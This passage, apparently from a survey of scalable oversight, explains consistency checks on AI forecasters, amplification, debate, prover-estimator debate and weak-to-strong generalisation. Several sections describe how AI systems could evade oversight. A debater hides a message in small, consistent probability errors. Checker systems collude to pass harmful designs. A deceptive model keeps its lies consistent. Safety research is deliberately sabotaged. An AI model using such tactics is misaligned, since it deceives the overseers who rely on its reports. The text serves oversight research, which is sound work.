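Consistency checks could in principle expose these errors without anyone judging a position. If a program's evaluations were consistent, a position it rated as won would stay won as long as it played its own best moves. If the program plays those moves and still loses, it must have contradicted itself. But someone has to test the right positions, and in Go it took a specially trained opponent to find them.

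### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues also tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasts of distant events. GPT-4 was clearly inconsistent on 11 percent of pairs of a question and its opposite, and on 59 percent of tests of Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. GPT-3.5 did worse on both. When asked to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 denied bail in 78 cases where it would have granted bail to someone with a worse criminal record. Both models are long out of date, but newer ones still contradict themselves.

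Researchers need a common unit to compare different kinds of contradiction, and money is one option. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that an event will happen and a 60 percent chance that it won't. If the forecaster is willing to bet at these odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor with no opinion about the event can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20 and will pay out exactly $1 whatever happens, so the forecaster is certain to lose 20 cents.

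A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the forecasts break the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency as the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which is 10 cents in this example. This equals the smallest adjustment that would remove the contradiction, which is to move both forecasts by 10 percentage points, to 50 percent.

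Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a betting rule that treats contradictions near certainty as more serious. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Forecasts of 60 and 60 percent score 0.041. They count any score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for 50 and 60 percent. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent miss a total of 100 by the same ten points as 50 and 60 percent, but score 0.057.

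Researchers applied ten logical consistency checks to forecasters built on eight language models. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on more than half of the pairs that combined a question with its opposite. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028, so people can compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

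Consistency would be very useful if it showed which forecasters to trust. To test this, Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score, a measure of forecast error. They used questions with known outcomes, some from forecasting websites and others based on news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that less consistent forecasters were always less accurate, in exact proportion.

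| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites: the two chances add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditionals: chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy very well. The check on opposites was unreliable, and all ten checks together did only slightly better than a knowledge test unrelated to forecasting. A second way of scoring violations, based on expected random variation, raised the combined figures to 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency and accuracy are probably related partly because better models are better at most things.

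Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match between consistency and accuracy among 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But the models' accuracy barely differed, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data. Consistency was also fragile, as GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less consistent when the request mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent.

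### Wrong answers that pass the checks

A chess evaluator that gives every position a value of 0 would be useless, but it would pass all four of the chess rules perfectly. It would treat mirrored and rotated boards alike, and its evaluation would never change after a forced or recommended move.

A forecaster that always answers 50 percent does nearly as well on the checks. Paleka and colleagues note that it passes several of them, and their formulas imply that it passes seven of the ten. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. That check was also the best predictor of accuracy on the website questions, perhaps partly because low-effort answers fail it.

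To show that the chess evaluator is wrong, people need a position whose value they know. Checkmate is one, because the rules make it a loss, but the evaluator gives it a 0. In principle, the values of finished games determine the value of every other position. Suppose an evaluator is right about every finished game and gives every other position the value of the best available move. Then it must be right about positions one move from the end, then about positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the start.

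In practice, there are far too many positions to check. The recommended-move rule also tests only the move the program recommends, so a program that misses a winning sacrifice can still pass.

Most questions about the world lack even this theoretical guarantee. Suppose a system greatly overestimates how fast polar ice will melt. It gives a 95 percent chance that the sea will rise by more than half a metre by 2100, 80 percent for more than a metre, and 40 percent for more than a metre and a half. If the evidence supports 60, 30 and 5 percent, all three forecasts are badly wrong. Yet the probabilities decrease as the rise gets larger, as they should, and the system can make the probabilities of each event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. A consistent false belief like this is an error that a system makes in the same way everywhere, so its answers never contradict each other.

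Logic only rules out sets of answers that could not all be true together. False answers that could all have been true will pass every check, for the same reason that no procedure can distinguish two worlds with identical evidence. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent. Anyone who bet against this forecaster would almost surely win, but no set of bets guarantees a profit.

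Real models often repeat the same error from one test to the next. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) varied financial questions in ten ways and recorded how often the answers of two leading model families stayed the same. Of all the wrong answers, 60 percent had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in most of these cases the model gave the same answer every time. Agreement alone cannot catch such errors, but these tests mostly concern variations on a single question, and checks that link different questions might catch some of them.

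### Training a model to pass the checks

Consistency checks are attractive for training because they need no answer key. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for consistency, since faults such as flattering users involve changing an answer that should stay the same. They warn that a model could pass the checks with unhelpful answers, for example by being too cautious ever to contradict itself, and recommend combining this training with other objectives.

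In the simplest version, a model answers a question many times and earns a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. Suppose it starts out giving a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent. Training rewards the wrong answer, so it becomes more frequent, and accuracy on that question falls from 40 percent towards zero. Encouraging the model to explore other answers is one possible remedy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if the encouragement treats all answers alike, it can keep the model giving the right answer some of the time, but can't make that answer more common than a wrong one the model initially gives more often.

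Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried this reward on several small models. It helped the ones that already had extra training in mathematics, whose most common answers were presumably more often right. A general-purpose model improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after about 500 training steps as its outputs converged on a single answer. The reward worked for one weaker model only after the researchers trained that model on worked solutions with correct final answers.

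Rules that connect different questions are harder to exploit, but a model can still satisfy them without becoming more truthful. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a small language model against a simulated bettor and penalised the model for every guaranteed profit the bettor made. Contradictions between statements and their negations almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs the model also lost its ability to answer simple reasoning questions. In some collapses the model gave everything a 50 percent chance, and in others it gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Eight of ten runs avoided collapse when the training also penalised wrong answers to the bettor's questions that had known answers.

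Improving a model's performance on one consistency check doesn't necessarily improve it on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, clear contradictions between opposites fell from 11 to 3 percent of pairs, but contradictions between reworded questions rose from 13 to 17 percent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that also answers related questions and adjusts its answers to make them consistent with each other. This made its answers more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency under other rules.

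Arithmetic helps explain why removing a contradiction gains so little. Take the forecaster that gave 60 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite. Whatever happens, its squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The nearest consistent forecasts are 50 and 50 percent, with squared errors of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The correction always reduces the total error, but only by 0.02, and the corrected forecasts give no information about which outcome is more likely. Only the total is sure to improve. If the event happens, lowering its forecast from 60 to 50 percent has made that forecast worse.

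The best recent result comes from adding real outcomes. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could look up news. They then trained a second model to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for related questions. Its training penalised contradictions, but it also penalised errors on past questions whose outcomes were known. On 1,587 new questions it compared with other methods as follows:

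| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of rules about totals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Revision by a language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than the two that left some, and one of them made the forecasts worse than they were at the start. When the researchers withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning from their trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent, so most of the gain seems to depend on the evidence behind the forecasts. The training also relied on known outcomes, which don't exist yet for questions about 2100.

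### Using many different checks

Paleka and colleagues accept that a bad forecaster can pass any single check, but they expect it to be hard to pass many different ones without a consistent picture of the world. This is largely right. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, asked about 14 events that all depend on which of four ranges a share's return falls into the next day. A consistent forecaster can choose only three numbers freely, instead of 14, because the chances of three ranges determine the fourth and then all 14 answers. This rules out nearly every careless set of forecasts. But logical consistency does not determine those three numbers, and if they are wrong, further questions about the same four ranges will produce more wrong answers that agree with each other.

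Varied questions help most when they connect an answer people can't check to one they can. A system that overestimates how fast the ice will melt by 2100 will probably also overestimate the melting over the next five years, which satellites can measure. If its five-year forecast is sensible, people can ask why the melting should speed up so much afterwards. The system then has to drop its forecast for 2100, contradict itself, or make more false claims, some of which people may be able to test.

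This pressure is weaker on a system that is trying to deceive. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might one day detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for people, who forget what they have said, but a very capable system might easily keep its lies consistent, especially if it saw all the questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single request, its contradictions almost vanished. People should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, so that the system can't adjust its answers to fit.

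Nobody can run every possible consistency check. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether a set of probabilities is fully consistent is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast on every large set. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI system look for the checks that the first is most likely to fail, much as the genetic algorithm did for chess.

People could test a system's assessment of a plan, such as one for detecting deception in language models, by asking in different wordings how likely the plan is to work against various models and under various conditions. Contradictory answers would be a good reason to distrust the assessment. But if the answers all rest on the false assumption that every deceptive model leaves a particular trace in its internal activity, they could still agree, and people might discover the error only if they caught a deceptive model that left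 no such trace.

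## Splitting questions into parts and letting AI systems debate

Consistency checks can miss a false assumption when every answer about a plan rests on it. A person who cannot judge the whole plan may still be able to judge a small piece of it, including the piece that contains the mistake. Several of the best-known proposals for scalable oversight rely on this idea. They differ mainly in who picks the pieces and how many pieces people have to look at.

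### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. It works as follows:

1. A person gets a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of a model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer straight away, without the splitting.
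4. The person uses the improved model to take on harder questions, and the process repeats.

The training in the third step reduces the amount of work. If every question splits into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million small questions. But if the model has already learned to answer questions one level down, the person needs only ten answers at a time. A related idea, "factored cognition", leaves out the training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time.

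In the same year, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which splits up the judging instead of the answering. Developers first train helper systems on tasks whose results people can rate unaided. People then use these helpers to rate the results of harder tasks. One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Rating a whole novel takes many hours, but helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, so people can train a helper for it more easily.

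Both methods require that the answers to the parts contain everything that matters for the whole task, and that the person know which parts to ask about and how to combine the answers. Adding a long list of numbers meets these conditions, since the sum of 1,024 numbers always equals the sum of the first half plus the sum of the second half.

### Judgements that seem to need the whole view

A detective novel is harder to split. Suppose a different helper summarises each of its 30 chapters, and a person uses the summaries to judge whether the author gave readers a fair chance of solving the crime. The solution in chapter 30 depends on a stopped clock mentioned in chapter 2, but the helper summarising chapter 2 has no reason to include the clock.

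The person can fix this by telling every helper the solution and asking whether its chapter contains a clue. That works because the person knows what to ask. But a contradiction could involve any of the chapters, and there are 435 pairs of chapters and 4,060 groups of three. Choosing which groups to ask about seems to require an overview that the person lacks.

Safety research has the same problem. Suppose a plan has one team train a model to stop showing a suspicious pattern of activity, while another team relies on that pattern to detect deception. Reviewers who each saw only one team's work could reasonably approve both parts, even though the first team's training would remove the pattern the second team needs.

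Defenders of these methods can reply that people also think in small steps, so any judgement a person can make must be divisible in principle. This may be true, but it doesn't help much if nobody can write the steps down. For example, an experienced editor can often tell that a book doesn't work long before they can explain why.

The evidence is mixed. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. The results were sensible but matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5 percent of books. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split this task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined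 verdict was unreliable.

Small errors also add up. If a person judges each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a sound argument with 100 steps will pass every check only 37 percent of the time. Allowing a few failed steps would let more sound arguments pass, but it would also pass arguments with one fatal flaw.

### Critiques of critiques

Another option is to have someone else find the part that needs checking. A reader who can't review a long proof may still be able to judge an objection to its fourth line. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still.

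They first tested this on people. Thirty-two graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions in each of five subjects and up to 20 minutes per question. Some answered the questions. Others saw two of these answers, with the reasoning behind them, and wrote a critique that ended in an answer of their own. A further group saw two answers and two critiques before answering. Averaged over the five subjects, the results were:

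| What people did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answered the question | 64% |
| Judged two answers | 76% |
| Judged two critiques of two answers | 80% |
| Majority vote of answers, for the same effort as the 80% | 76% |
| Majority vote of critiques, for the same effort as the 80% | 79% |

Accuracy rose by 16 points, but most of the gain came from putting more work into each question. With the same total effort, a simple vote did nearly as well.

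The next experiment used AI answers to questions that the models handled better than the participants did. On difficult maths problems, people alone scored 44 percent and the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63 percent. When the model criticised its own answers, its critiques gave the right answer 62 percent of the time, and people who judged those critiques reached it 70 percent of the time. So people improved on the work of a model that was better at maths than they were. But adding another level of critique lowered their score to 66 percent, and it lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each level is easier than the last.

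Wen, Lou and colleagues also left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. This was reasonable for their purposes, since the model's attempts at such questions would all agree. But it removed the questions on which a model had a consistent false belief, which are the ones where overseers most need help.

A third experiment, with only AI systems, shows why these cases are difficult. When the model Qwen2.5-14B criticised two correct answers, it ended with the correct answer 98 percent of the time. This fell to 56 percent when one of the answers was wrong and to 1 percent when both were. The model mostly repeated what it was given. Newer models are probably much better at choosing between a right answer and a wrong one, but a critic that shares the mistake it is reviewing has no basis for objecting to it.

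### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Developers hold the debates during training, and afterwards the system can answer questions without debating.

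Suppose systems A and B disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. A says it is 50,007 and B says it is 50,000. The judge has the list but no time to add it up.

1. A has to give a sum for each half of the list. It gives 24,800 for the first 512 numbers and 25,207 for the last 512. The judge confirms that these add up to 50,007.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. B has also done the sums, and it disputes the second half, which it puts at 25,200.
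3. A splits the second half into two groups of 256 and gives a sum for each. B disputes one of them, and they continue in this way.
4. After ten halvings a single number is left. A says it is 56, B says it is 49, and the judge looks at the list.

The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A billion numbers would take only 30 halvings. If A's total is correct, A can give the correct sum at every stage, and B will lose no matter which half it disputes. A's best strategy is therefore to give the right total.

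Debates in ordinary language are supposed to narrow in the same way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Stopping as soon as the answer seemed obvious could have been too early, so the debate continues until one side can add nothing that would change the judge's mind. The debate can still be short, because the systems follow one line of argument and leave out everything else about the two places.

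Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting. Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas a debater who writes in English can make things up. If the other debater denies what was said, the judge still needs some way to check who is right.

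### The complexity result and optimal play

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives an idea of how much debate could extend the range of questions a judge can settle. Suppose the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H can solve some problems alone, but it can settle a wider class, called NP, if someone else proposes solutions and H only checks them. NP includes questions like whether a timetable without clashes exists.

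Debate adds replies. System A wins on a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, A can choose an opening statement x₀, and then a response to each of B's replies, so that H rules in A's favour whatever B says. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Checking every number in turn would take far longer than the age of the universe, but two systems that both knew the count could settle a dispute about it by halving the range 1,000 times.

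The result assumes "optimal play", meaning that both systems always make the best possible statement, however much computation it takes to find. It also requires that the judge never make a mistake and that training produce systems that play this well. In the dispute over the sum, B could easily work out which half was wrong, but for many problems in PSPACE, no known method would find the flaw in a reasonable time. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the result as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

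*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes the assumption of unlimited computation. In its version of debate, the side with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when it can use only efficient strategies. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could judge, even though the judge looks at only a small part of it. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

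### Obfuscated arguments

An honest debater without a complete argument to refer to may be unable to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after it arose on its own in debate experiments.

Suppose N is a 600-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes of 300 digits each. System A claims that N is prime. A quick test shows that N is not prime without revealing its factors, so both systems know that the claim is false. The debate then goes like this:

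1. A points out that if N were not prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root. This is true.
2. A divides the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 groups and claims of each group that it contains no factor of N.
3. Only one of the 1,000 claims is false. B knows this but can't tell which one it is, because that would require information about the factors, and no published method can factor such a number with today's computers.
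4. B has to choose a claim to dispute. If the groups are equally likely to contain the factor, B picks the false claim one time in 1,000. Otherwise the debate moves to a claim that is true, and A wins.

B loses 99.9 percent of the time, even though both systems can determine that B is right. In this example the judge could run the quick test and skip the debate, but most arguments about research or policy have no such test.

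A judge who rejects any argument that rests on so many unsupported claims would block dishonest arguments, but also honest ones. If N really were prime, A could make the same 1,000 claims, all of them true, and B would be just as unable to find a mistake, so the judge would see the same debate. A superhuman system's best arguments may well be long, and this rule could exclude them.

### Prover-estimator debate

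In reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the second system find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

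In the example, the estimator gives each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 percent. These estimates are consistent with exactly one claim being false, so they do not support the conclusion that N is prime. The prover has to show that an estimate is wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. If it picks a claim at random, says that 99.9 percent is too low, and is scored by the size of the error, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. Its average gain is therefore zero, and the false argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw.

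Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against any dishonest prover, using not much more compute than the prover. An honest prover can also win if it has a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

The argument about the 1,000 groups is not stable. Lowering each probability from 100 to 99.9 percent can change the conclusion from certainly true to certainly false. So even if N were prime, the prover would lose with this argument and would have to find another, which it could do because every prime has a short certificate that a judge can check. A program with many overlapping tests is a better candidate for a stable argument. The estimator may doubt that any single test means much, but if the case for the program needs only 600 of 1,000 tests to be sound, and about 900 are, small doubts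 about each test don't change the conclusion.

If a true claim has no stable argument that the prover can find, the judge will reject it. That makes the method less useful but not less safe. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements anyway. This seems right for most questions of policy or strategy. It is less convincing for long mathematical proofs, where a single bad step invalidates the proof, but a proof checker can verify those.

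An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. The guarantee depends on people judging the smallest claims correctly and on training that finds the strategies in the proof. Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, so the absence of such arguments from the results is not very reassuring.

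### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments on debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models argued about a short story. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate, and language-model judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on maths, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see the whole question, and found smaller and less consistent benefits. Debate may have helped in the first study largely because it brought the judge relevant quotations, but a superhuman system's overseers will often have all the evidence and still not understand it.

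*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied that situation. A model called the proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model read the exchange and judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer argued without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a view it didn't hold. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

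They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
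| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Debate greatly helped three of the five pairs but did not help the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points.

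The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge became much less likely to check the solution once there was a critic. It treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

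They recommend measuring in advance whether the critic beats the judge. Like sandwiching, this works only on problems with known answers.

A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. However, debate's theoretical power comes from long exchanges. The judge of the 1,024 numbers needs ten rounds to get down to one, and the complexity result needs even more. Perhaps one good objection is enough for problems like those in the study, or perhaps the models cannot yet narrow down a dispute. Replies might also matter more during training, which the study did not test.

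Debate has also been disappointing in at least one test close to the safety proposal. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone AI judge at spotting deliberately sabotaged safety research. Splitting the work among many agents, each looking for one kind of sabotage, seemed to do somewhat better, though the difference could have been chance.

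### Oversight across a widening gap

In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play several games, including Debate and Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify who is secretly working against them. They measured general ability with Elo ratings like those used in chess, and modelled how well each side played at different ratings.

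"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses results from games between AI models to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, people trust a weak model, which oversees a slightly stronger one. If this goes well, people trust the stronger model too, and it oversees the next. When the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for Debate and 13.5 percent for Mafia. In both games, the chance fell further as the final system became stronger.

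By the standard rating formula, a player 400 points behind has an expected score of about 9 percent, so both games give the overseer some help. But the Debate figure still means failure almost half the time. Every handover in a chain of overseers must also succeed, so if each of three has an 80 percent chance, the whole chain has a 51 percent chance. The exact figures for Debate and the other game apply to particular setups and to models from 2025, and a better version of debate might do much better. Still, the claim that debate works is incomplete unless it states the size of the gap between the overseer and the AI.

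### True statements with another purpose

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater usually has many honest ways to win and can choose among them for its own reasons. A system arguing correctly that a safety plan will work could draw all its true examples from cases where people were wrong to distrust AI. The judge would reach the right conclusion about the plan but might be less careful next time.

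The paper analyses a simplified version of this. A debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. Small errors go unpunished because the judge can only check a report approximately. Suppose the judge tolerates errors of up to two percentage points. Where the true figure is 50 percent, the debater could report 51 to convey one hidden message and 49 to convey the opposite. If each report sets the odds of a recorded yes or no, a single result reveals almost nothing about the message. But 10,000 results would include about 5,100 or 4,900 yeses, and anyone who counted them could identify the message about 98 percent of the time. In the paper's model, the information in each report grows with the square of the error, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

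The proposed remedy is for the judge to look for errors that persist in the same direction over many rounds. This limits what a dishonest debater can do, but it takes more work from the judge and stops only this type of hidden message. A debater who sends a message by choosing which true examples to mention is harder to catch, because each statement is accurate.

### Whether debaters can learn to be right

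Most of the theory describes what ideal debaters would do and leaves open whether training produces them. There may be a winning strategy that no training process can find. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that learning should be central to the subject.

They also ask why an AI system would know more than its judge. The complexity results assume that it can do far more computation than the judge, but intelligence alone doesn't enable a computer to solve the hardest cases of every problem. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably succeeds because it has learned regularities in the proteins that exist in nature. If superhuman systems mostly get their advantage this way, the important question is how they can learn the right things from a judge who doesn't know those things.

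Lechner and colleagues study a model in which the debaters start out uncertain about how the judge decides. They see the judge's verdict after each debate but never the correct answer. In some cases, two competing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Competing debaters look for whatever wins the current debate, which may not be what teaches them most about the judge. But cooperation is dangerous if the debaters have goals that the judge doesn't share.

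A judge's mistakes can also cause the debaters to make many more. For some problems that debaters could learn with d mistakes if the judge were perfect, k wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10 and k is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the learner is shown the correct answers except for 100 wrong ones, a problem of similar difficulty would lead to roughly 140 mistakes. Both figures ignore constant factors. These are worst cases, and real problems may be easier. But people will make some mistakes as judges, and the result shows that a low error rate among them does not ensure a low error rate in the system they train.

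### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI safety, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that part of the conversation covered scalable oversight in depth. Yudkowsky began by saying he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not make superintelligence safe. Irving, now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

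In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that playing AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other well enough to coordinate. If one system checked another's designs, the designer could commit to sharing its eventual gains with any checker that let a harmful design through, and both would be better off than if the checker had reported it. He also argued that human raters make predictable errors, so a system trained on their verdicts will learn to exploit those errors.

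Irving's case for debate depends on the judge having very little to do. When a debate works, a person has to get only the last small step right, and the opposing system has a strong incentive to lead the person to that step. Prover-estimator debate answers the most serious known theoretical objection, since an honest system no longer has to find a flaw that its opponent has hidden. Irving still does not consider the matter settled. He wants more experiments with human participants, and he thinks there is little evidence so far that the major companies' safety plans will scale to superintelligence.

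Yudkowsky's second argument is partly empirical, and experiments on how often judges err at the last step could weaken or strengthen it. His first is harder to test because current models may be unable to coordinate in the way he describes. Debate gives the two systems opposite rewards during training, which should discourage cooperation. But if they developed goals other than earning those rewards, both might gain by fooling the judge. The theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't cover this possibility because it assumes the estimator is trying to win.

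## Relying on what the system already knows

Debate gives a judge arguments but still depends on the judge's own understanding. Other methods try to use the system's understanding instead. A system that can write a complicated program probably also represents internally whether the program does what the user asked. If so, instead of working out the answer themselves, people only have to get the system to report it, which researchers call elicitation.

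Eliciting an answer differs from teaching because the system already represents what people are asking about, and they only have to indicate which thing it is. If they were teaching it which molecules are toxic, they would have to supply facts it lacks, and it would learn falsehoods from wrong labels. Suppose a system has 1,000 ways of sorting statements into two groups, one of which separates true from false. In the best case, ten correct labels can pick that one out, because ten yes-or-no labels can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

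Even inaccurate labels may be enough to identify the system's representation of truth. If people label 1,000 statements as true or false and get 60 percent right, sorting the statements by truth will match about 600 of their labels. An unrelated way of sorting will match about 500, give or take 16, so the two are easy to tell apart. But the system may also represent what people would say about each statement, and sorting by that will match all 1,000 labels. The human simulator in the thought experiment about the two reporters sorts statements this way.

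Elicitation also cannot produce knowledge the system lacks. At best, people learn what the system represents as true, and the system may be mistaken or have no answer.

### Weak supervisors and stronger students

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested elicitation with a small language model in the role of the people and a large one in the role of the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

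1. Researchers train the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for some task. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. They train the large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

The student could simply learn to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. If it becomes more accurate than the supervisor, that is weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns and colleagues measure it as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

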